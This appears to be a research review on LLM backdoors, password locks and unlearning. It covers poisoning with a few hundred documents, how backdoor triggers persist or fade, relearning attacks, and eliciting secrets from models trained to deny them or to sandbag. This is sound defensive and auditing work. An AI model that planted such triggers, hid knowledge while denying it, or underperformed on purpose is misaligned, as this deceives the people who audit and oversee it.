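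Training on text without the trigger can do very little to prevent a backdoor if new poisoned documents keep arriving. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and scattered 250 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but they learned the backdoor as well as the smaller models did.

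The trigger can weaken once training no longer includes those documents. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger slowly lost its effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training. In one version, the trigger weakened faster than in another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They compared only three versions and don't offer a general rule for how the mixing affects the rate.

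Souly and colleagues also built something very close to a refusal lock, though as an attack. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The model mostly still refused when a similar-looking string replaced the trigger. This is better evidence that a trained key can be precise than Liu and colleagues' test with random wrong keys, which almost certainly included none that resembled the real key.

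Training on one trigger affects other triggers much more. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into Qwen3-8B, which they used as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools). The backdoor made the agent do something harmful, such as transferring money, when it met a trigger such as a particular city or language. They then trained in a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, as a defender might who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. In 115 experiments, the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In many of the other cases, the old trigger still had an effect, and sometimes it set off the new action.

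Huang and colleagues then trained the agent to behave normally when it met the second trigger. This training did not involve the original backdoor, but afterwards the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. A defender without the original trigger can therefore sometimes train the triggered branch using a trigger of their own. This qualifies the two-branch argument a good deal, because the model seems to use some of the same mechanisms for every trigger it has learned. The method was less thorough in models that began with two to four backdoors, where it erased only about 36% of them. But when Huang and colleagues directly trained away one of the original backdoors, they also removed 52 of 60 others.

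This could be a problem for our firm whenever it changes its passwords. Suppose it trains in one random string for the personnel department and later adds another for the legal department. When Huang and colleagues used two triggers of the same type, such as two cities, the second training always either erased the original trigger or left it setting off the new action. If passwords behave like cities, the personnel password might stop working or start to open legal files. A fine-tuning customer who doesn't know a secret withholding tag might similarly weaken it by training the model to ignore some other tag. Both are extrapolations from one agent model and a few harmful actions, but a firm could easily test the first by trying every password after each change.

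A model may also retain some recognition of a trigger that no longer works. Huang and colleagues looked at which words the model's internal layers favoured as it began its answer. In the example they show, the decontaminated agent did its assigned harmless task even with the original trigger in the prompt, but words connected with the trigger still ranked among the ten strongest candidates at intermediate layers.

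### Triggers under ordinary later training

The sales office only wants to tune the assistant on its letters. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of later training, which isn't aimed at the backdoor, affects a trigger. They taught three programming models to upload a file of credentials to an attacker whenever they came across a certain comment in the code. Then, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, they fine-tuned the models on successful solutions to programming tasks. This took 3,000 updates, three times as many as they had used to insert the backdoor, and was followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The attack success rate here is the share of 100 prompts containing the trigger on which the model issued the upload command.

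| Model size | After insertion | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning barely reduced the rest. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted more in larger models. These results don't show that pattern, but three models are too few to be sure.

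The exact survival rates are less certain than the pattern. In an earlier run, where the datasets for the different stages partly overlapped, 40% of attacks still worked on the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, and 49% on the 3-billion one. Reinforcement learning sometimes appeared to strengthen the backdoor. When the trigger was in the first possible position in the task, success on the 30-billion model rose from 6% to 12%, but that is a difference of only six prompts and could well be chance. In the run with overlapping data, a rise from 51% to 70% on the 7-billion model is harder to attribute to chance. Zhan and colleagues leave open what caused these increases.

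They explain the fading with a formula for what one step of ordinary training does to the triggered branch. Write *L_t* for the loss on triggered prompts, which is low when the backdoor is strong, and *η* for the step size. *G_t* and *G*_clean are the gradients of the triggered loss and of the loss on ordinary data, and θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step. Then

$$L_t(\theta') \approx L_t(\theta) - \eta\, G_t \cdot G_{\text{clean}}$$

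If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and ordinary training unintentionally strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, training weakens it. If they are at right angles, the training step does not change the triggered branch, and the two branches behave as if they were separate.

For all three models the product was negative at the start, so ordinary training weakened the trigger's effect from the first step. The product was least negative for the 7-billion-parameter model, which also had the strongest backdoor initially and kept the most of it. The formula holds only for small steps, and the gradients change during training, so it can't be used to predict how much of the backdoor will remain after a long training run.

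The training data also seems to matter. When Zhan and colleagues continued training the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data for another 3,100 updates, the success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on solutions the model hadn't seen lowered the rate to 2%. Unlike the old solutions, the new ones were failed attempts at their tasks, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

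If the trigger were the firm's password, these results would mean that after the sales office's tuning, a personnel officer with the right password might get an answer only one time in five. That would be inconvenient but wouldn't leak anything. In the main runs, the models never issued the upload command on the 100 matching prompts without the trigger at any point tested during reinforcement learning, though with 100 prompts, a true rate of up to about 3% could easily go unnoticed. This doesn't show that a salary would stay hidden, because training on the subsidiary's records would reward the model for stating pay, whereas nothing in the developer's data rewarded the models for uploading credentials.

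When a trigger makes a model withhold information, the same fading causes a leak. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, although they present the backdoor as an attack rather than a protection. They trained small models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and to reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the prompt contained a string of rare tokens. The string therefore works like a "do not disclose" tag. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, which lacked the string, and afterwards on programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

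In Llama-3.2-1B, the string produced the refusal 87% of the time at first, 4% after training on the clean reviews and 2% after training on the other tasks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate fell from 46% to 0%, but the trigger was never well trained, since it worked less than half the time to begin with. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, still refused 70% of the time after the clean reviews and less than 30% after the other tasks.

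These models are very small, and film reviews aren't secret information. But a firm might do something like the first round of tuning, which trains the model to answer the same sort of question when the tag is absent. If the success rate of a "do not disclose" tag fell from 87% to 4% this way, the model would answer almost every tagged question without anyone having attacked it. An operator who relies on such a tag needs to retest it after every update, even if the new data looks harmless.

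How a backdoor is inserted also affects how well it survives later training. Cui and colleagues inserted some backdoors by editing the weights directly instead of training on examples. These worked only 49–69% of the time at first, but in the two larger models they barely weakened after either round of tuning. Cui's team and Zhan's both showed that an attacker who tries to make a backdoor persist can make it far more durable under the same later training.

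That durability would be useful to the firm if its trigger were a secret tag, inserted by the server, that makes the model withhold salaries. With a password lock, the durable behavior would be disclosing salaries when the password is given, not refusing when it is missing. The personnel department's password would keep working for years, but training on the subsidiary's 20 records would still lead the model to give out salaries without it.

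## How to tell withheld knowledge from knowledge the model lacks

Suppose an auditor fine-tunes a copy of the firm's locked assistant on some of the staff records and then asks it for everyone else's salaries. If the copy gives the right figures, the fine-tuning may have made the model disclose salaries it already stored, or it may have taught the model enough about the firm's pay scale to work them out. If the copy gives wrong figures, the model may never have stored the right ones, or the fine-tuning may have failed to make it disclose them.

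Much of the work on this problem comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning can raise a model's score on questions about things it never learned. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the TOFU dataset's 200 fictitious authors and fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it had no prior knowledge of these authors. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly, which Feng and colleagues attributed to accidental patterns in the questions. A tester who saw the same rise in a locked model could easily mistake it for a leak. The UK AI Security Institute also got false positives in an exercise on finding models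 that hide abilities, because training raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing.

### The held-out record test

The remedy is to fine-tune on some records, test on others, and do exactly the same to a model that never had any of them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced the split for testing unlearning. For a password lock, the firm can also use the password to find out how much there is to recover. The whole test goes like this:

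1. Invent 200 staff records, drawing each salary at random from a wide range. Train the model on them and lock it.
2. Make a control model from the same starting point with the same training, including the lock, but with 200 different invented people.
3. Split the original records into two halves of 100 people. Ask the locked model, with the password, for the salaries in the second half. The share it gets right is *k*.
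4. Fine-tune the locked model and the control on the first half, without the password, using the same settings.
5. Ask both models for the salaries in the second half, without the password. The locked model's share of right answers is *a* and the control's is *b*.

The recovery is then

$$R = \frac{a - b}{k - b}$$

The top line is what the locked model recalls beyond what the fine-tuning could have taught any model. The bottom line is the most there was to recover. Some invented results show how to read it:

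| Invented case | *a* | *b* | *k* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning released the salaries | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| There are only five pay grades, so guessing is easy | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| The fine-tuning brought out nothing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0 |
| The model never stored the salaries | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | undefined |

In the first row, *R* = (0.85 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.92, so the model disclosed nearly as much without the password as with it. In the second row, a quarter of the answers are right, but the control scores almost as high.

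The last two rows look identical to anyone without the password. An outside auditor who can't measure *k* has to ask the developer for *k*, or for the model's recall before it was locked, and trust the answer.

A low *R* can also mean that the fine-tuning damaged the model's memory of the second half. The tester can check this by asking for those salaries again with the password after the fine-tuning. If recall with the password has dropped from 0.92 to 0.30, the attack destroyed most of what it was looking for, and a gentler one might have found it. (The password itself may also have faded, as backdoor triggers sometimes do under later training, so a drop isn't proof of damage.)

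### What a score of zero allows

Suppose the locked model gives none of the 100 held-out salaries. If the attack can recover a share *p* of such records, the chance of seeing no recoveries in *n* independent records is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

So a perfect result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or six people on a staff list of 200. With only ten held-out records, it is compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

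The bound applies only to the attack that the tester ran. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result. A tester who tries only one learning rate may well miss knowledge that another would release. But the best of 36 scores tends to be slightly too high, because some scores will be high by luck. The control should therefore go through the same search and also be judged by its best score.

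### Why the records must be independent

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and *U* the unlearning process. The process has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. If the firm had trained the model on a salary of 58,900 for Ilse Brandt instead of 61,400, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

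A working password-locked model cannot meet this definition, because its weights must still produce the salary when the prompt includes the password. The held-out record test therefore measures how easily someone can get the salary from such a model without the password.

This measurement is valid only if the first half of the records reveals almost nothing about the second. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studied facts that break this condition, using a synthetic set of family relationships and biographies in which some facts follow from others. If one record lists Ilse Brandt as Jonas's sister, a model can name his sister without Jonas's own record. Salaries are linked in a similar way when colleagues share a pay grade or a manager always earns a tenth more than her deputy.

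The control accounts for some of this, since it can learn the pay scale too. But as *b* gets closer to *k*, the test has less left to measure and *R* becomes noisier. Random salaries avoid the problem. The tester should also split the list by person, not by question. Feng and colleagues had ten questions for each author, so splitting the questions at random would put the same people on both sides.

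Deeb and Roger tried to ensure that fine-tuning on some questions would not teach a model the answers to others. They removed overlapping questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, and sorted the subjects of the MMLU exam into broad groups with little in common. They also paired randomly generated names with random birth years. A model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after fine-tuning on the rest, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

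### What the test found about unlearning

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and applied three unlearning methods. The first trained the model to assign lower probability to the unwanted text while keeping other text likely. The second, called RMU, disturbed the model's internal activations when it processed text on the unwanted subject. The third trained the model on wrong answers. They then fine-tuned each model on 628 of the questions the unlearning had targeted and tested it on another 157.

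Every unlearning method failed to remove facts learned in pretraining. After the fine-tuning, the models' scores on the held-out questions were at least 88% of the original model's after the same fine-tuning. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one test, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still recovered the "forgotten" dates of historical events.

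The result was different for the birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, as our firm's model learned its staff records. RMU again hid them without removing them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. That rate isn't adjusted for what a model that had never seen the birthdays would score, which is about 31% if the original model knew nearly all of them. These two methods may therefore have removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are relatively superficial and easy to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, and they warn that results on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. The firm can't use either method to restrict access to salaries anyway, because removing them from the model would also deprive the personnel department of them.

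Another of their experiments comes closer to a lock on particular people. A model could hide all birthdays, in which case fine-tuning on some might release the others, or it could hide only the birthdays of certain people. Deeb and Roger built the second kind deliberately:

- They taught the model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right.
- They then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. The facts in the first half stayed untouched.
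- Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the open ones was 82%.
- Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

This is a problem for a restriction that covers 20 people out of 200, although Deeb and Roger are unsure how well an artificial case like this transfers. They also point out that the test could fail if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network. Training on some of the facts might then not release the others, and the tester would wrongly conclude that they were gone.

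Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with a newer Llama model of the same size. The original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered that to 28.7%, and fine-tuning on the other questions raised it to 54.6%. With 25% as a rough stand-in for the control, *R* is (54.6 − 25)/(57.6 − 25), or about 0.91. With the most resistant combination of methods they tried, fine-tuning raised the score only from 25.9% to 31.6%, an *R* of about 0.20. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to their method changing the model in directions that later training reverses slowly. That could produce a low score even if the knowledge remained, so a longer or different attack might still recover it.

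A model sometimes scores low on a knowledge test because its general abilities are damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack, meaning fine-tuning intended to bring unlearned knowledge back, on 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model. Two versions, made with RMU and a variant of it, regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Several others regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. A tester should therefore measure the model's general ability before treating low recovery as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

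### Tests that can teach the answer

Many relearning tests don't hold out any facts from fine-tuning. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, fine-tunes the unlearned model on the facts it was meant to forget and measures how many return. The method does badly on this test, but a model that had never known the facts would learn some of them too. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also fine-tunes on the forgotten facts, but it compares the result with a model retrained without them, which can at least show whether the unlearned model learns the facts faster than one that never knew them. For a firm, either test gives weaker evidence than recovering a held-out salary would, because the attacker already has every fact that comes back.

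Fine-tuning on other data avoids most of this problem. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After fine-tuning on five examples from outside the forgotten material, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five unrelated examples can hardly have taught the model that much biology. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning on harmless data can restore the target facts even when the data doesn't contain them, and attributes much of the effect to syntax. A tester who wants a strong attack should probably phrase the fine-tuning examples like the test questions, and use the control to measure how much of the gain comes from practice with the format.

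Prompts can also contain answers. Feng and colleagues examined a version of the GCG attack that searches for one 100-token string to put before every question. Such a string can hold roughly 1,500 bits if the vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. They estimate that the attack's score of nearly 55% on fewer than 1,300 biology questions requires about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain the answers.

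That is an argument about capacity, and the attackers had optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so they are unlikely to have packed hundreds of answers into it directly. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a further test, in which they trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used that model and seven of the questions to find a string. Putting this string before the same questions raised the accuracy of the original model, without that training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information from the overfitted model, or it may have made the original model better at multiple choice. A string found using a model that had not seen the questions would have helped to separate these explanations.

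Our firm's salaries would fit in such a string. A salary with 1,000 possible values takes about 10 bits, so 100 salaries take about 1,000 bits. An auditor who optimises a prompt should use only the first half of the records to do so, then test the prompt on the second half and on the control.

Results also depend on whether the model chooses an answer or writes one. With the GCG string, the model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues graded the letter it chose, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap, especially against one of the two unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger used multiple choice, so their 88% may overstate how much a model could write without seeing the options. A tester checking whether a salary has leaked should therefore have the model write the number.

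### How good the control needs to be

The standard comparison in unlearning research is a model retrained without the data in question, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models. That is true when the model learned the data in pretraining. Our firm added its records afterwards, so it can go back to the model it started from and train again without the data in question.

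In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) did this with nine small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on two sets of invented facts and then tried to remove one set. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same data without the facts to be removed. Researchers usually check whether the unlearned model behaves like such a control on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that models could do well on this check and still retain the facts when the wording changed. On paraphrases not used in any training, the log-probability of the supposedly removed facts was on average 2.82 nats higher than that of facts the models had never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. The firm should therefore ask for Brandt's salary in wordings that the lock's training never included.

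When Yang and Yeung retrained their control model on the same data, randomness in training typically moved its scores on individual facts by up to 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5. A small gap between the locked model and a single control may therefore be noise, even if the control is good, so it is worth training several.

The paper also uses a comparison that needs no retrained model, based on invented facts of the same kind that no model was trained on. If a model predicts the restricted facts better than these, after adjusting for how well the base model predicted both, it probably still retains them. In all 45 test cases, this comparison flagged the model that had not forgotten anything, and in 44 it correctly cleared the retrained control.

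The screen's results depended heavily on the number of unused facts. With four restricted facts and four unused ones, even a perfect separation has a 1 in 70 chance of occurring by luck. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 candidate models at once, so that result could never be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests, and the screen rejected none of 820 candidates. With 16 unused facts, it rejected 498 of them. A firm can easily invent extra employees to supply more unused facts, so it has little reason to use too few.

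Passing the screen is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, though. Yang and Yeung also built models that kept the knowledge but had the restricted answers pushed far down in the final output. In 12 of the 45 cases, these models passed every test that relied only on outputs. A password lock is meant to push answers down this way when the password is missing, so the firm shouldn't rely on such a screen to clear a model.

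### Models trained to keep a secret

Fine-tuning isn't the only way to look for withheld knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The word appears nowhere in its training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
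- Another behaves as though its user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.
- The third follows an instruction that arrives in the prompt in an encoded form, and refuses to reveal what the instruction is.

The researchers first confirmed that the models knew their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, each model did about as well as an ordinary model given the secret in its prompt. This check serves the same purpose as *k* in the record test. The researchers then gave a smaller language model, the auditor, a conversation with the secret-keeper and the output of one elicitation method, and asked it to guess the secret.

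Prefilling the model's answer worked best overall. When the researchers started the answer with "My secret is:", the auditor guessed the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The auditor did similarly well when the researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation, possibly because the training had taught the model to withhold secrets only when writing as the assistant. Filling the prompt with examples of assistants revealing secrets did not work on these models, and adding random noise to the activations helped little.

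A guess between two genders is right half the time, so the 90% corresponds to about 0.8 on the scale of *R*. The encoded instruction was in the prompt, not in the weights. Prefill was largely ineffective at revealing the single word, which is the secret most like a salary. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed that one English word, and they had notably more success when they combined prefill with a request for the word in another language. An auditor looking for "61,400" could similarly ask for Brandt's monthly pay, or for the figure written out in French.

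### Why activations may not show the secret

An auditor with access to the weights can also look for the secret in the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues tried two main tools. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which words are most probable at that point. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the activations down into features, many of which people can label with a concept.

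When users asked ordinary questions and the models had to use their secrets, both tools significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. They generally gave no benefit when applied to the original models, which had not been trained on the secrets, so the improvement came from the secrets. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

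When someone asked for the secret directly, the tools still helped in two of the three settings, but less than prefill did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without recalling the secret. A question about Ilse Brandt's pay contains everything the model needs for a refusal, namely her name and a word like "earn". It can decline on that basis and never look up the figure. In the notation used earlier, with *h*_θ(*x*) for the activations on a prompt *x*,

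$$I(\theta; Y) > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad I(h_\theta(x); Y) = 0$$

The weights depend on Brandt's salary, but the activations on this prompt don't, so no tool can find the figure by reading those activations. Deeb and Roger note a similar failure with RMU, where simple classifiers trained on the activations did poorly even though jailbreaks could still extract the knowledge.

A tester should therefore read the activations on prompts that require the model to use Brandt's salary, such as a request to rank Brandt and two colleagues by pay without giving amounts, though the locked model may refuse that too. It also makes sense to first run the tool with the password in the prompt. If the tool can't find the salary even when the model is about to write it, its failure without the password isn't evidence that the model lacks the salary.

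Activation tools can look more effective than they are when a test model is trained only on examples related to its secret. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models this way, without mixing in unrelated conversations. The narrow training left traces of the secret throughout the activations, which made the tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. After the researchers retrained the models with at least ten unrelated examples for each relevant one, most of that advantage disappeared. A firm that trains a test model only on staff records could overestimate its tools for the same reason.

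### A case nobody built for research

Researchers planted all these secrets. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026) instead studied Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models refuse some questions and answer others falsely, so they combine features of a refusal lock and an imitation lock. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

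The researchers had a language model generate 960 questions, selected 100 that a censored model answered especially inaccurately, and kept 90 of those for the test. They used an uncensored model to collect more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might contain, and another to check them. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it. They recovered 26% of the facts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two models they studied most closely, and 73% after fine-tuning it on examples of honest answers about unrelated matters.

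The fine-tuning examples contained none of the censored facts, so the models can't have learned the facts from them. The gain also didn't depend on examples written by an uncensored Western model, since examples regenerated by the censored models generally worked better. This is about as clear as evidence gets, outside a controlled experiment, that fine-tuning released knowledge the models already had. It still lacks a control like *b*, because nobody has a copy of Qwen that wasn't trained on text about these events. Some of the facts are also guessable. For example, a model could infer that people use candles to remember the protests, because people mourn that way almost everywhere.

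The model may still be withholding the other 27% of the facts, or it may not know them because it has only 8 billion parameters. The study has no equivalent of a password that would show which explanation is correct.

Prompting also worked well. The most effective methods included dropping the usual chat format, so that the model simply continued a text, and putting 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the censored question. Both also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Random chat examples helped too, which suggests that the extra text disrupts the censorship more than it encourages honesty. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation had worked very well on the models trained to keep secrets, but it made the two Qwen models' answers worse. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that works on a planted secret will work on a real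 restriction.

The censored models could also recognise their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues presented a model's answer as another system's and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged nearly as well as an uncensored one. Simple classifiers that read the model's activations did about as well on the smaller model and somewhat worse on the larger. The researchers had trained these classifiers on unrelated statements, each shown once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. Sparse autoencoders revealed little that wasn't already obvious from the text. As a further test at our firm, the auditor could show the locked model several possible salaries for Brandt, attribute them to another system, and check whether it picks the right one more often than the control does.

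### When fine-tuning misses what a prompt can find

The held-out record test uses fine-tuning, which is usually a stronger attack than a prompt, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports a case where it was weaker. On a password-locked version of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, full fine-tuning on correct examples brought accuracy to only 18%, and a lighter form of fine-tuning to 21%. Writing the start of the model's answer gave 50%, and putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 51%. A tester who tried only fine-tuning might have concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

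The study's own method also reached 52%. It looks for attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms. It then trains a small adjustment to those heads alone. The method can find these heads in a locked model without the password by comparing the model's activations with and without a prefilled answer. The study doesn't claim that the loss of coordination causes the underperformance.

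Even the 18% contained a clue, because guessing among four options would have given about 25%.

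## What makes a restriction last when the attacker can fine-tune

Suppose the firm finds in these tests that a little fine-tuning makes its model disclose salaries. It can harden the restriction, move the records into a removable part of the model, keep them out of the model, or leave the restriction unchanged and limit what users can do to the model. The most important factor is how much information about Ilse Brandt's pay remains in the weights that everyone uses.

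### Training against simulated tampering

To harden a restriction, a developer attacks the model during training. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy to disclose what it should withhold, and then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. After many rounds, the weights should be in a place from which further training can't easily reach disclosure. With θ for the weights and *A*(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack *A*, the developer minimises

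$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{withhold}}(A(\theta))\big] + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

The first term is small if the model still withholds the salaries after an attack, averaged over the simulated attacks. The second is small if the original model still does everything else well, and *c* balances the two. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, follows this general plan.

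The average covers only the attacks that the developer simulates. If each of them runs for 50 steps, the formula does not penalise a model whose restriction fails after 500 steps, or at a different learning rate. Longer simulations would help, but every update to the model already requires running a whole simulated attack.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other teams independently tested TAR and found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. The paper also says that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo tamper-resistant methods in general. In the paper's own experiments, an attack of about 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion parameters took 17 hours on two GPUs. At that rate, 500 steps would take less than an hour.

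O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and hard to train reliably. They tested a similar method that combines circuit-breaking with simulated attacks on the model's activations. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The sales office could therefore accidentally undo this kind of hardening by fine-tuning the model on its letters.

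A defence that works against one kind of tampering may also fail against another. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also depended on the model's architecture and whether it had already been through safety training.

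A password lock is probably harder to protect with tamper-resistant training than the harmful abilities such training usually targets. A developer who wants nobody to have an ability can try to damage it, but our firm has to keep the salaries intact for the personnel department. The network can therefore still retrieve Brandt's salary, and an attacker's fine-tuning only has to reproduce the password's effect on that retrieval. Nobody appears to have tested tamper-resistant training on such a lock, but on present evidence it might stop a customer who fine-tunes briefly and carelessly.

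### Putting the records in a removable part of the model

In ordinary training, every document can change every weight, so the firm can't later identify the weights that hold the salaries. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) sets in advance which documents can change which part of the network. Its procedure for removing knowledge is called Expand, Route, Ablate. It adds spare neurons to the model, directs what the model learns from certain text mainly into those neurons, and deletes them after training. A few steps of fine-tuning on other text then repair any damage from the deletion.

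They tried this on a very small model, with 28 million parameters, trained to write children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to write stories about forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the training text. When they labelled only some of these stories, the method removed this ability better than every alternative they tested, including leaving the labelled stories out of training.

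Routing worked better than leaving the labelled text out of training because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once part of the network specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to train that part too. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the activations, and that position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. For our firm, absorption could help when a manager mentions Brandt's salary in an email that nobody thought to mark as confidential. But absorption is only a tendency, so the firm can't assume that it will capture every such email.

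Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer, and treats each kind of text differently:

| Text | What runs during training | What the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted (the staff records) | The whole model | Only the reserved part |
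| Unlabelled | The whole model | Everything |
| Labelled as open | The model with the reserved part set to zero | Only the shared part |

The method in the last row trains the model to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer permanently sets that part to zero. In one experiment, the reserved part was only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned it on biology text and measured how much text it needed to predict biology text as well as a model that had kept that knowledge. The table compares their method with RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs activations, and with leaving the biology articles out of the training data.

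| How they removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The last figure is seven times the first, but more importantly, it matches the figure for the strictest filter. Even a model that never saw the articles learns biology if someone trains it on biology. The masked model took about as long to learn it, which suggests that little of the knowledge was left in the shared part. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower. All these models are tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues found that leakage of restricted knowledge into the shared part decreased as models grew, but only between 8 and 64 million parameters.

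A stronger claim holds if the firm correctly labels every document as restricted or open. The records then never change the shared part, and the reserved part is switched off whenever an open document changes the shared part. Replacing Brandt's 61,400 with 58,900 would therefore leave the shared part exactly the same. This satisfies non-interference, the strict standard that a lock in shared weights can't meet. The argument no longer holds if some text is unlabelled, because the reserved part is running while that text trains the shared part. It also doesn't hold if the records can update the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), which Shilov and colleagues allowed in one experiment.

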